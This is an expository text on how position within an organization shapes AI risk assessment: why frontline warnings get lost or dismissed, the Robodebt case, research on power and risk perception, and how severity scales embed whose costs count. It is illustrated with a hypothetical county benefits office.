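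Sometimes AI catches the frontline worker's errors instead. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied a tool that warned clinicians at Penda Health, a chain of Kenyan clinics, about possible mistakes. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. The clinicians missed a lot even though they worked closely with patients, so a deployer should not assume that frontline staff see all the current risks either. If the county office asks its caseworkers how often the AI will wrongly deny someone, it also needs to know how often caseworkers do so without the AI.

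### What each position misses

*Integrating incident data from five reporting systems to assess patient safety* (2010) compared five ways one hospital learned about problems. It sorted all the reports into the same 23 categories and found little overlap, so the hospital's list of problems would have depended on which source it used. Executives who toured the wards identified problems with equipment and supplies. Staff incident reports, mainly from nurses, drew attention to mix-ups such as mislabelled specimens. Patients often complained about communication, and malpractice claims were most often about clinical judgement. Physicians wrote half of the reports to the risk management office but only 2.5% of the staff incident reports.

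Frontline workers see individual cases well but often miss patterns across them. The crew member who noticed that a scheduling system always put the same colleague at the bar could see the whole pattern from one workplace, but bias in a system that many offices use is usually harder to see. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Sam Rickman had AI models summarise the case notes of 617 people in adult social care, producing 29,616 pairs of summaries from notes that differed only in the person's gender. Google's Gemma model used words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often for men, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A social worker reading one woman's summary can't spot this kind of bias because they never see how the model would summarise the same notes for a man.

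Frontline workers are also badly placed to notice slow changes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system recommends 20 denials a week to each of the county's 50 caseworkers and that 5% of them are wrong. If the error rate slowly rises to 8%, each caseworker goes from about one wrong recommendation a week to 1.6, and would need about half a year of careful counting before and after the change to be reasonably sure of it. Across the office, the number rises from 50 to 80 a week, which somebody could notice almost at once, but only if the office checks the denials and adds up the results.

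Rare, severe harms are even harder for a caseworker to notice. If one recommendation in 50,000 led to a disaster, the office would see about one a year, but a single caseworker would see one about every 50 years. A caseworker who has never seen this harm has no reason to rate it as likely, or even to list it. Practice doesn't help much. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites research on human monitoring showing that people are worse at detecting a signal the rarer it is and the longer they have to watch for it.

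Finally, frontline workers may never learn what happened to people after a decision. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Allegheny's call screeners did not learn the outcomes of cases, whether or not the county investigated them. Without this feedback, even an experienced screener has little chance to learn which judgements were wrong. In the benefits office, a caseworker may hear from applicants who complain about the phone line but not from those who gave up before anyone answered.

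Managers can see totals only for what the organization chooses to count. Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* covers a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, of AI tools that write up social workers' conversations. The researchers interviewed 39 social workers in 17 local authorities, as well as senior staff who buy and evaluate the tools. They found that the authorities evaluated the tools' efficiency rather than their effects on people who receive care. A director with these evaluations would know how many hours a tool saved but not whether it had misrepresented anyone.

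Supervisors are closer to the work, but they are partly judging themselves. Boden and colleagues suggest that managers may rate safety higher because good conditions reflect well on their own performance. For the same reason, a supervisor could understate unpaid correction time in the unit when the county office asks about it.

Affected people know best what a decision did to them, but they usually can't compare their case with others. A refused applicant can't tell whether the system refuses similar people more often. Some don't know there was a decision. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, the office investigated only about 30% of the reports it received, and many of the families it didn't investigate never learned that anyone had reported them.

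## Why do warnings fail to reach the people who decide?

Frontline workers often know about harms that directors don't, but their knowledge improves an AI risk assessment only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Employees may keep a concern to themselves. If they speak up, their managers may soften the message or drop it, and leaders who hear it may attribute it to ignorance or fear of change. Leaders may also know about a harm and go ahead anyway. The person who raised the concern may not be able to tell this from a warning that was lost or dismissed.

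### Keeping quiet

Employee silence means withholding a concern about work from people with the power to act on it. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in fields such as consulting, finance, advertising and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four had at some time felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought was important. Only about half felt comfortable speaking up in general.

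The largest share of interviewees (37.5%) had kept quiet about the performance or competence of a colleague or boss, followed by problems with how the organization works (35%), disagreement with a policy or decision (22.5%), and ethics or fairness (20%). A caseworker who thinks the county's new AI system denies the wrong people could be raising all four at once, since the complaint also reflects on the director who chose the system.

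Most interviewees gave more than one reason for their silence.

| Reason for keeping quiet | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience or low rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| An organization closed to criticism from below | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
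| Fear of hurting someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive boss | 20% |

An anonymous form would protect caseworkers' jobs and reputations, but it gives those who expect the office to ignore their answers no reason to fill it out. To change that expectation, the office would have to show what it did about earlier concerns.

The interviewees were part-time MBA students at one university who had volunteered for a study of when people speak up, and people with relevant experiences may have been more likely to take part. The figure of 34 out of 40 includes anyone who had kept quiet even once, so it shows that silence is a common experience but doesn't measure what share of concerns go unreported. Many caseworkers have less standing at work than MBA students and may find it harder to speak up.

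Morrison and Milliken, in *Sounds of Silence*, summarise their 2000 theory, which traces widespread silence among employees to top managers. Many managers fear criticism, especially from subordinates, which they tend to find less accurate and more threatening than criticism from above. Some also believe that employees only look after themselves, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization. Such managers rarely ask for feedback and react badly when they get it, so employees conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. In organizations with many levels, top managers seldom meet junior staff and have less reason to trust them.

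Managers may mistake silence for agreement. A director who has heard no complaints about an AI system could rate wrong denials as unlikely for this reason alone. Employees can also exaggerate the danger of speaking up, so even a manager who would welcome a warning may not get one. If someone criticises a policy and later misses a promotion, colleagues may connect the two even if they are unrelated.

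Later research supports part of this theory. Morrison and See's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies they ran with Caitlin Pan: a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers, and a survey of employees in many industries. People who felt they had little power at work were more likely to withhold concerns, but this effect was much weaker if they thought their supervisor was open to input. The experiment is useful because surveys alone can't easily show whether feeling powerless makes people quiet or keeping quiet makes them feel powerless.

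### Losing warnings on the way up

When a caseworker does speak up, the warning often has to pass through several managers. Suppose there are three between the caseworker and the director, and each passes on 70% of the warnings they receive. Only about 34% of warnings (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) would reach the director, even though each manager passes on most of them. With five managers, about 17% would.

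The 0.7 is invented, and the calculation assumes independence, meaning that a manager is equally likely to pass on any warning, whatever its subject or history. Real managers often have the same reasons for holding something back. Suppose half of all warnings are about routine matters and half criticise a project the director likes, and each manager passes on 95% of the routine warnings and 45% of the unwelcome ones. The first manager still passes on 70% overall. But after three managers, 86% of the routine warnings and only 9% of the unwelcome ones reach the director. The director receives 47% of all warnings, more than the simple calculation predicts, and could easily think that the channel works well.

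Independence also matters when several people notice the same harm. If ten caseworkers each send a warning by a separate route with a 34% chance of success, the chance that at least one arrives is more than 98%. If all ten warnings go through the same three managers, and each manager passes on either all of them or none, the chance is still 34%. The office would gain more from opening a second route to the director than from asking more people to use the first.

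The ten caseworkers may not send ten warnings, either. In the study by Milliken and colleagues, 26 of the 34 people who had kept quiet said that colleagues also knew about the problem and felt unable to raise it. Some had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to others. The director can therefore be completely unaware of a problem that everyone on the front line knows about.

In the calculation so far, a manager either passes a warning on or drops it, but people also tone down bad news. Psychologists call the reluctance to deliver bad news the "mum effect", a term from Rosen and Tesser's 1970 work. Milliken and colleagues cite studies by Read (1962), Athanassiades (1973) and Roberts and O'Reilly (1974) in which subordinates played down negative information to their superiors. Subordinates seemed most likely to do this if they wanted a promotion or did not trust their supervisor.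 But Milliken and colleagues acknowledge, citing a 1984 review, that the evidence is inconsistent, so it can't be used to predict how much a given manager will leave out.

Toning down a warning in a risk register could do as much damage as dropping it. Suppose a caseworker rates a harm 5 for severity and 4 for likelihood, a score of 5 × 4 = 20, and three managers each take one point off the severity. The director then sees a score of 2 × 4 = 8. If the office pays for remedies only for scores of 10 or more, it would do nothing, although no manager lowered the severity rating by more than one point.

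### Mistaking the reason for a concern

Some warnings reach leaders intact, but the leaders misunderstand why people are worried. For *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (2024), Kawakami, Coston and colleagues interviewed 16 people in three US public agencies that had considered or used AI tools in areas such as child welfare. Six were agency leaders, six worked in research and development, two were frontline leaders and two were frontline workers. Participants also suggested what agencies should consider before adopting an AI tool.

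Leaders and developers often described trying to "convince" frontline workers of the value of AI. They thought the workers' concerns came from a lack of technical knowledge, popular media or a fear that AI would replace them. One developer had explained that the tool was there to inform workers' decisions, but "no matter how much we voice that, that concern is present". Another hoped to reduce distrust by measuring the accuracy and fairness of the workers' own decisions, to show them how much human judgment resembles an algorithm.

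The frontline workers interviewed had other concerns. One had helped pilot a new tool and was frustrated by the claim that using it only meant pushing a button. The tool needed consistent data, which someone had to enter and check, and the worker said people who called it easy "don't understand" the work. The worker compared this to "death by a 1,000 cuts". A leader who explains again that the tool won't replace anyone doesn't answer this complaint, and may take the worker's continued opposition as proof of ignorance.

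Morrison and Milliken's theory of silence describes the same reaction. When employees criticise a planned change, managers may assume that the employees feel threatened or don't understand it, rather than that the change might be bad for the organization. A risk register might then list the caseworker's concern as "staff resistance", with training as the remedy, and omit the extra work and the poor data.

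Pilots don't necessarily correct this. One frontline worker said colleagues had tested a tool without really judging it. The worker suspected that they were afraid of insulting the developers, had no time or didn't know what feedback the developers wanted. Frontline staff also wanted to be involved earlier, when the agency was deciding what the model should predict and whether workers could overrule it. It may be too late to raise either question once a pilot starts.

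A warning may change nothing even when people understand it. In another agency, a researcher pointed out that a new tool would create extra work for frontline staff. Colleagues suggested filling in the data fields automatically, but the development team couldn't do this because it didn't control the data system.

Rank affects which concerns stop a project. In one study, an agency never used a risk score for child maltreatment because a director opposed it. The director, who had been a teenage parent and belonged to a minority, had wondered how the algorithm would have affected their own family. The manager of the development team thought the director was mistaken and the score would have been low. A research worker in the same study, who could not block a tool, had repeatedly objected that the tools advanced the agency's goals rather than those of the people it served, and said colleagues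 were tired of hearing it.

The study included only two frontline workers, and the agencies' contacts chose whom the researchers met, so it can't show how often leaders get the reasons wrong. Some workers elsewhere probably do fear for their jobs, as leaders assume. But leaders can easily check whether they have understood a concern by writing it down and asking the person who raised it to correct the text.

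### When managers undervalue the work

Leaders are more likely to dismiss a warning if they think little of the expertise behind it. Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work*, argue that this happens repeatedly in social work, home healthcare and school teaching, which employ mostly women and pay relatively little for the education they require. Drawing on research and their own fieldwork, they describe six failures that reinforce one another:

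1. Managers and developers misunderstand what the work involves. The risk score used in Allegheny County predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years, while call screeners have to judge whether the child is in immediate danger.
2. Organizations put their own targets before workers' needs. In home healthcare, for example, they have invested heavily in care robots, which can add to caregivers' workload.
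3. Developers leave workers out of the design. Allegheny asked screeners for their views only after the model existed, in surveys that mainly checked whether they had understood a short training session.
4. Evaluations favour the AI. If the test is how well a decision predicts removal within two years, a screener who correctly spots an immediate danger may get no credit for it.
5. Workers have to use the tool. Screeners were expected not to disagree with the score "too often", and some feared for their jobs if they did.
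6. Workers get the blame when a tool disappoints. School districts and developers often attribute the failure of classroom technology to teachers' lack of skill or interest.

The six steps don't always happen in this order. The process becomes a loop when a failed tool makes the workers look less competent, because managers are then even less likely to consult them about the next tool.

Allegheny County's feedback forms show how a warning can fail even when it has a direct route to the developers. Screeners could use the forms to comment on a score, but one said the response usually consisted of "explaining to you why the score is actually right". The people who answered treated disagreement as an error to correct, which may help explain why the fault in the tool's scores lasted more than a year.

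The pressure not to disagree also hides some of the screeners' doubts. Kawakami and colleagues describe screeners who kept to a kind of "budget" of disagreements and saved them for the families who needed them most.

People with more power can make their objections felt by not using a tool. Judges could ignore software that predicted reoffending without fearing for their jobs. Doctors ignored many early tools for medical decisions, and Kawakami and colleagues argue that this pushed developers to find out what doctors needed. Home health aides have had no such influence. A 2022 survey found only nine studies of technologies to support them, and in seven the aides were one of several groups of users.

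The argument is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of cases, not a measurement. The researchers chose three occupations they already knew well, and some of the evidence comes from their own earlier work. Judges and social workers also differ in more than status, since the law protects judges' independence. To find out how much status matters, someone would have to compare how organizations handle similar complaints from high-status and low-status staff.

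### What happened to the warnings about Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated system that the Australian government used to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. It used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning, but the records of a Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, let us follow individual warnings through two departments. The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy.

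The system divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported for each fortnight. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Their yearly income was $26,000, so the system assumed they had earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work. DHS demanded money back unless they could prove this assumption wrong. The demands went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so people might need payslips that were several years old. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

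Officials saw the flaw before the scheme began. The table traces six warnings. Its sources are the Royal Commission's findings, as reported in The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), and an article in The Canberra Times. In the Australian public service, a director is a middle manager and a secretary is the head of a department.

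| When | Who warned | Position | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Jason Ryman and a colleague, DHS | Director and colleague | Ryman felt short of time and pushed the proposal forward |
| 2014 | DSS's own lawyers | Specialists | Senior DSS officials did not mention the advice when they met the Ombudsman in January 2017 |
| November 2014 | David Mason, DSS | Acting director | DHS kept developing the proposal |
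| January 2015 | Murray Kimber, DSS | Branch manager | A brief told the minister that the law would have to change, but the paper for Cabinet left this out |
| February 2017 | Colleen Taylor, DHS | Frontline compliance officer | Taylor wrote to the secretary, and the scheme continued |
| 2018 | Renée Leon, DHS | Secretary | The Royal Commission found that the chief counsel overstated the case that the scheme was legal |

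Mason warned clearly that averaging income over a long period "does not accord with legislation", because the law requires officials to assess income fortnight by fortnight. The legal problem reached ministerial level in February 2015, when DHS sent Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, a brief acknowledging that the plan would need a change in the law. Five weeks after Morrison approved further work, the Cabinet committee that decides on spending approved the scheme based on a paper that mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

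The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS officers while the two departments were preparing the proposal. The calculation with three managers and a probability of 0.7 describes a case like this poorly, because the warning got past several people before at least one official deliberately misled others about the plan.

The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, should have provided a separate route for warnings. In January 2017, after strong public criticism, the Ombudsman's office began investigating the scheme, but it relied on the same two departments for information. According to the Royal Commission, DSS eventually sent the 2014 legal advice together with a newer opinion that the scheme was lawful, and falsely said the plan had changed in between. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that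 the scheme complied with the law, which gave DHS a reason to resume it after a pause.

Frontline staff had little influence either. Taylor, who dealt with the debts every day, told colleagues that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people, and retired in mid-2017. Other staff gave the Royal Commission their accounts anonymously because they feared repercussions. They said that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal (Johnson, 2023, *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report*).

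### Did the leaders already know?

The Royal Commission found a good deal of evidence that the people in charge knew about the problems with averaging, in which case they did not lack warnings. It concluded that Morrison had understood from the brief that averaging was likely to produce wrong results and needed new legislation. The same brief linked averaging to more than 866,000 checks on recipients and savings of about $1 billion. According to InQld (2023), the Commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, then secretary of DHS, knew the Cabinet paper was misleading and stayed silent, aware that Morrison wanted the scheme and that the savings depended on averaging.

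The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) lists similar conclusions about the wider public service, including "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The Royal Commission wrote that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, but "the path taken was to double down" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2023). A public service taskforce later found that Campbell, Leon and ten other officials had breached the code of conduct, according to SBS.

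The anti-corruption commission examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it and found that two of them, Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Wilson, a deputy secretary of DSS, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found that the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, had not engaged in such conduct. But it was deciding whether their conduct was corrupt, so clearing them doesn't show that they were unaware of the legal problem. Campbell could have had an innocent reason for staying silent if she believed that DSS had dropped its objection, but when the commission asked, she could not recall anyone telling her that it had.

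How much leaders knew also differed between people and over time. In 2015, the Cabinet committee approved a paper that hid the problem, so the committee as a whole had no chance to weigh it. Morrison and some senior officials had much more information, and the Royal Commission's findings support the view that they knew enough to stop the scheme or at least to ask questions about it. The public criticism from 2017 makes it hard to believe that leaders were unaware of the harm, although the Ombudsman's conclusion may have reassured some of them that the scheme was lawful. Some people did not know about the problem because others who did had decided to continue.

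The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made recommendations that address both problems. To get information to the top, it proposed that the agency genuinely consult frontline staff when designing new programs, and that managers have a process for responding to their feedback. It also wanted senior staff to spend time in frontline jobs. However, a hospital trial of managers' visits to wards suggests that such contact helps little unless managers fix the problems they hear about. The Commission also recommended that proposals to Cabinet include any legal advice on whether the law must change, so that ministers can read it themselves instead of relying on a summary.

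None of this would stop a leader who knows about a harm and wants to continue. To address that, the Royal Commission recommended that department heads and their staff be legally required to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman's investigations. The anti-corruption commission reported in 2026 that the government had carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

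## How does position change the weight given to a harm?

Even if the county benefits office gives its director and a caseworker the same complete list of harms, they will probably score the harms differently. In the earlier example, both rated wrong denials 4 for severity, but the director rated the likelihood 2 and the caseworker rated it 4. Disagreements like this can come from different information, stakes or values. The office needs to know which, because sharing information only settles the first kind.

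### Information, stakes and values

Information mostly affects how likely people think a harm is. The director may have counted the appeals that applicants won, while the caseworker also remembers people who never appealed. If the two share this information, their scores should move closer together.

Stakes are what a person stands to lose, either by bearing a harm or by having to answer for it. An applicant who is wrongly refused may not be able to pay the rent. The director faces no such hardship, but would have to explain a data breach to the county board and perhaps to a court. Each may honestly think their own problem is the serious one, and better figures won't change that. The office can at least ask both the people who would bear a harm and the person who would answer for it to score it.

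People with the same information and no personal stake can still disagree because their values differ. Suppose a stricter setting on the AI system would prevent 100 wrong payments a month and cause 10 more wrong denials. One person may reject it because the law entitles everyone who qualifies to help, while another may accept it because the money belongs to taxpayers. Data can't settle this disagreement, so somebody has to decide and give reasons.

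The three causes are hard to separate because a person's position affects all of them. A director sees different reports than a caseworker does, risks a different kind of blame, and may have got the job by sharing the priorities of the people who chose them. The office can partly separate the causes by showing both assessors the same figures, letting them score again, and asking each to explain any difference that remains.

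### Does power itself make people see less danger?

Some psychologists think having power makes people more optimistic about risk. If so, the director might give harms lower scores than the caseworker does, even if they had the same information, stakes and values.

*Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (Anderson and Galinsky, 2006) reports five studies with students on how power affects the way people see risk. Some studies measured how powerful the students generally felt. Others used priming, prompting students to think about power in the hope that they would then act as if they had it. According to a press release on Newswise, students who felt more powerful were more optimistic about their futures, including things they could not control, such as avoiding airplane turbulence. In the second study, students primed with power gave lower estimates of dangers such as floods, fires and heart disease.

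The third study is the closest to a decision about AI, because other people would bear the loss. Students chose between plans for a car manufacturer that had to close plants and lay off workers, and those primed with power were more likely to choose the riskier plan. In the last two studies, powerful participants were more willing to have unprotected sex and to reveal information in a negotiation. Anderson and Galinsky found that the effects were weaker when the powerful person felt responsible. This supports naming an owner for each harm in the risk register, although an owner who feels responsible only to the board may still pay little attention to applicants.

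Power might also make it harder to see things from someone else's point of view. In a 2006 experiment, participants drew a capital E on their foreheads. If the researchers had prompted people to feel powerful rather than powerless, their E more often looked right to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them. In related experiments, powerful participants were less likely to consider that others might not know what they knew. A director with this problem might forget that most applicants have never heard of the appeals process, and so underestimate the harm of wrong denials.

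But this finding has not replicated well. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the E task in person and with online participants in the United States and Britain. Only the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33, which is compatible with no effect or a moderate effect in either direction. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one other attempt, Many Labs 3 (2016), which also found no evidence that power affects perspective-taking.

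The effect on risk-taking also looks small. Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues (2021), in *The problem of demand effects in power studies*, recruited about 1,630 people online and compared two ways of making them feel powerful. In the usual priming method, some people wrote about a time when they had power over another person, while a comparison group wrote about a time when someone had power over them. In the other method, people got a little real power by deciding how to share five lottery tickets among five other participants, while a comparison group just watched the tickets being shared out.

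Everyone then rated their own willingness to take risks from 1 to 7 and did two tasks for real money. In one, they pumped up a virtual balloon that earned more with each pump but could burst. In the other, they chose between a guaranteed sum and a lottery. Power raised the self-ratings by 0.17 points, about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary), but had no significant effect on either paid task.

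Khademi and colleagues suspected that participants in priming studies work out what the researchers expect and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. When asked to identify the hypothesis, 39% of participants who had written about power got it right, compared with 20% of those who had shared out lottery tickets or watched. Sharing out tickets is a very weak form of power, though, and the study provides little evidence about how ten years of running an organization affects someone's judgment. It also measured risks people took for themselves, while a director mostly takes risks for others.

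A much larger body of research supports a link between power and how people think and act. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) of 813 samples and 269,534 participants, supports the theory that power draws people's attention to rewards, while a lack of power draws it to threats. The effect on rewards was larger, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026). If this is right, a director may be more likely to overrate an AI system's benefits than to underrate its harms, and a form that covers only harms would not show the problem.

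However, Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) argues that a meta-analysis will be biased if researchers published mainly their successes or tried several analyses until one worked. That criticism concerns priming in general, but Khademi and colleagues cite a review of 399 power experiments in which more than half of the manipulations used priming. An organization therefore has no good reason to assume that power itself distorts its director's scores, and should look first at what information the director gets and what is at stake.

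### What two minutes of information did to managers

If the weight managers give a harm depends partly on what they know, it should change when they learn something new. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues tested this in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (2025), a Melbourne Institute working paper. In November 2025 they recruited 1,995 people in the United States and the United Kingdom who supervise at least one employee, from first-line supervisors to senior leaders, and randomly assigned each to watch one of three videos of about two minutes.

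The first video, shown to the control group, described AI companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek and made no claims about productivity or jobs. The second presented evidence that AI makes people more productive, such as a finding that programmers complete coding tasks 56% faster with it.

The third video was about AI and jobs. It told managers that:

- AI can automate over half of the tasks in 46% of occupations.
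- A single industrial robot reduces local employment and wages by about 1%.
- Employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to the least exposed after ChatGPT's release.
- Automation by AI could affect about 300 million jobs worldwide.
- The head of Ford expects AI to replace over half of white-collar jobs in America.

It ended by warning that adopting AI "could displace certain roles within your team" and leave the employees concerned out of work.

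Managers who watched the video about jobs were less willing than the control group to adopt AI in their teams (by 0.40 standard deviations) and to argue for it at work (by 0.44). About two in three of them scored below the control group's average, compared with the one in two expected if the video had no effect. They also planned to hire less, by about 0.2 standard deviations. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, probably because more than 70% of the managers were already positive about AI. But among managers whose teams rarely used AI, it increased willingness to argue for AI by about 0.2 standard deviations.

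Managers' position therefore does not fix the weight they give to a harm. Merritt and colleagues estimate that greater perceived risks account for about 30% of the fall in willingness to adopt AI, and lower perceived benefits for about 40%. These shares are only suggestive, because the researchers randomized the videos and not the beliefs. The video described AI as able to do much of people's work, yet it lowered managers' view of AI's benefits, so learning about one harm seems to have made the whole technology look worse. This matters for a risk register, where each row is treated as a separate judgment, because a director who has just heard about one serious failure may well judge everything else about the system more harshly too.

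The video gave managers statistics about the economy, and its last sentence told them that people in their own team could lose their jobs. The experiment can't show which of the two had the effect. Managers who had planned to hire more staff cut back their AI plans the most, which suggests that the warning about their team played a part. It is also unclear whether managers would react as strongly to harm to strangers, such as benefit applicants.

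There are other reasons not to expect the same effect in a real organization. The video was one-sided and wrong in at least one place. It claimed that a single robot cuts employment by 1%, but at that rate a few hundred could eliminate nearly all of a city's jobs. Right after each video, managers had to pick its main message from a list before answering the questions about AI. Khademi and colleagues found that a similar check made participants more likely to guess a study's purpose, so some managers may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The survey measured only intentions, minutes after the video, so nobody knows whether any manager bought less AI.

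### Experts who score on behalf of others

An organization that can't reach the people a system affects may ask experts to judge on their behalf. The largest recent example is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and can then change their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, but experts mostly rated only those they knew about.

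One question was how vulnerable seven groups are to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Vulnerability meant how exposed a group is to a risk and how badly it would be hurt. AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as consumers and employees subject to AI decisions, had median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Infrastructure providers, which supply computing power and data, had a median of 2 for most.

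The experts also rated how responsible each group is for dealing with the risks. For most risks, the affected stakeholders had median ratings of 2 or 3, while developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as regulators, had 4 or 5. The people who would be harmed are therefore mostly not the people who would be accountable for the harm. The same is true in the county office, where the director is accountable for the system but its mistakes affect the applicants.

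The panel's ratings are useful for comparing many risks, which no single applicant could do. The experts also agreed strongly about who is most exposed. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of the experts were within one point of the median and more than 60% chose the median itself. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5 and 14% of those with a median of 3.

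But the experts' agreement doesn't show whether affected people would agree with them. The panel rated how exposed the public is, and nobody asked a sample of the public how bad each harm would be for them. An expert can reasonably judge that benefit applicants depend on an automated decision, but may not know whether they would find a wrong denial worse than a month's delay, or mind losing a familiar caseworker. The category also groups someone who sees a misleading advertisement with someone who loses their income, so a high median for the whole group doesn't show a deployer which of its own applicants need protection.

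The position of AI risk experts may also affect how they weigh harms. Saeri and colleagues note that some experts volunteered for the study and may worry more than others. They also cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than generalists with a record of accurate forecasting did. Of the panel, 79% came from Europe or North America and 68% were men.

The study also shows how hard it is to separate information from values. Saeri and colleagues think that disagreement about who is vulnerable is largely factual, so better evidence could settle it. Disagreement about who is responsible is largely about values, since it depends on how far back along a chain of causes someone thinks blame should go. An office could sort its own disagreements this way before paying for more data.

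### The values in a severity scale

Even if everyone had the same information, the form's definition of severity could still favour one position. Vei and colleagues argue that most work on managing AI risk takes the view of the companies that provide or use the systems, focusing on reducing liability and following regulations while largely overlooking the effects on customers, citizens and vulnerable groups.

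Suppose the county office rates severity by yearly cost, with 1 for less than $10,000, 2 for up to $100,000, 3 for up to $1 million, 4 for up to $10 million and 5 for more. The rating then depends on whose costs somebody decides to count. The table uses invented figures, which assume that caseworkers miss 500 wrong denials a year. Of these applicants, 100 appeal successfully, costing the office $400 each, and the other 400 lose $3,000 each.

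| Harm | Likelihood | Cost to the office | Score | Cost to applicants or staff | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 4 | $40,000 | 2 × 4 = 8 | $1,200,000 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Applicants give up | 4 | $0 | 1 × 4 = 4 | $900,000 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Unpaid correction time | 5 | $0 | 1 × 5 = 5 | $150,000 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Data breach | 1 | $2,000,000 | 4 × 1 = 4 | $200,000 | 3 × 1 = 3 |

The scores use the caseworker's likelihoods, all of which the director has accepted. If the office pays for remedies only for harms that score 10 or more, it would fix none of the harms if it counts its own costs and three if it counts everyone else's. A caseworker who filled in the first version honestly would give the same scores as the director, because that scale measures only the office's money. A harm can even look like a saving, since the office keeps the $1.2 million it should have paid to the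 400 people who never appealed.

Counting applicants' costs also involves value judgments. It counts a $3,000 loss the same for a wealthy person as for a family behind on rent, and there is no obvious way to include the humiliation of being accused of fraud.

Saeri and colleagues tried to solve this problem with a scale that covers ten areas of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. Each level has a description for each area, so experts can compare different harms. But this means the scale equates some harms with others. The top of the "substantial" level pairs 99 casualties with a loss of $100 million, or about $1 million per casualty. The top of "severe" pairs a million deaths with $10 billion, or only $10,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues did not intend these as prices, and they warn that the descriptions may not be equivalent. After a pilot, they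 raised the financial threshold for "catastrophic" from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year.

A wider choice of harms can also change which ones seem important. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, the category of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth out of 24, compared with 20th on the severity scale. Only experts in a given area rated its severity, which may explain some of the difference, but part of it may also reflect concerns that the scale doesn't capture.

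A deployer can avoid some of these problems by scoring harm to the organization and harm to people separately and not adding the scores. The director would then have to explain in writing why a harm that scores 8 for the office and 16 for applicants should wait.

### The case for managers' weights

Managers may have good reasons for giving a harm less weight than the people it affects do. Someone who suffers a harm, or sees it every day, can reasonably ask the organization to prevent it, but a manager has to consider what else the organization could do with the same money and staff.

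Suppose the office requires a second person to review every denial. With 50 caseworkers each recommending 20 denials a week, that means up to 1,000 reviews. At 15 minutes each, they would take 250 hours a week, or a little over six full-time employees. If the office can't hire anyone, six of its current staff would have to stop processing new applications, and applicants would wait longer. Those applicants don't appear in the row for wrong denials, so a caseworker scoring that row doesn't have to think about them.

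Rejecting an AI system can also do harm. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, children whose reports were reviewed with a risk score available had fewer hospital admissions for injuries, so a manager who refused the score over its possible harms might have left more children in danger. The ratings by Saeri and colleagues don't help with this choice because the experts ranked how dangerous the risks were without weighing the costs and benefits of reducing them. Taking risks can also pay off, since powerful people may take valuable opportunities that others avoid, according to the Newswise press release.

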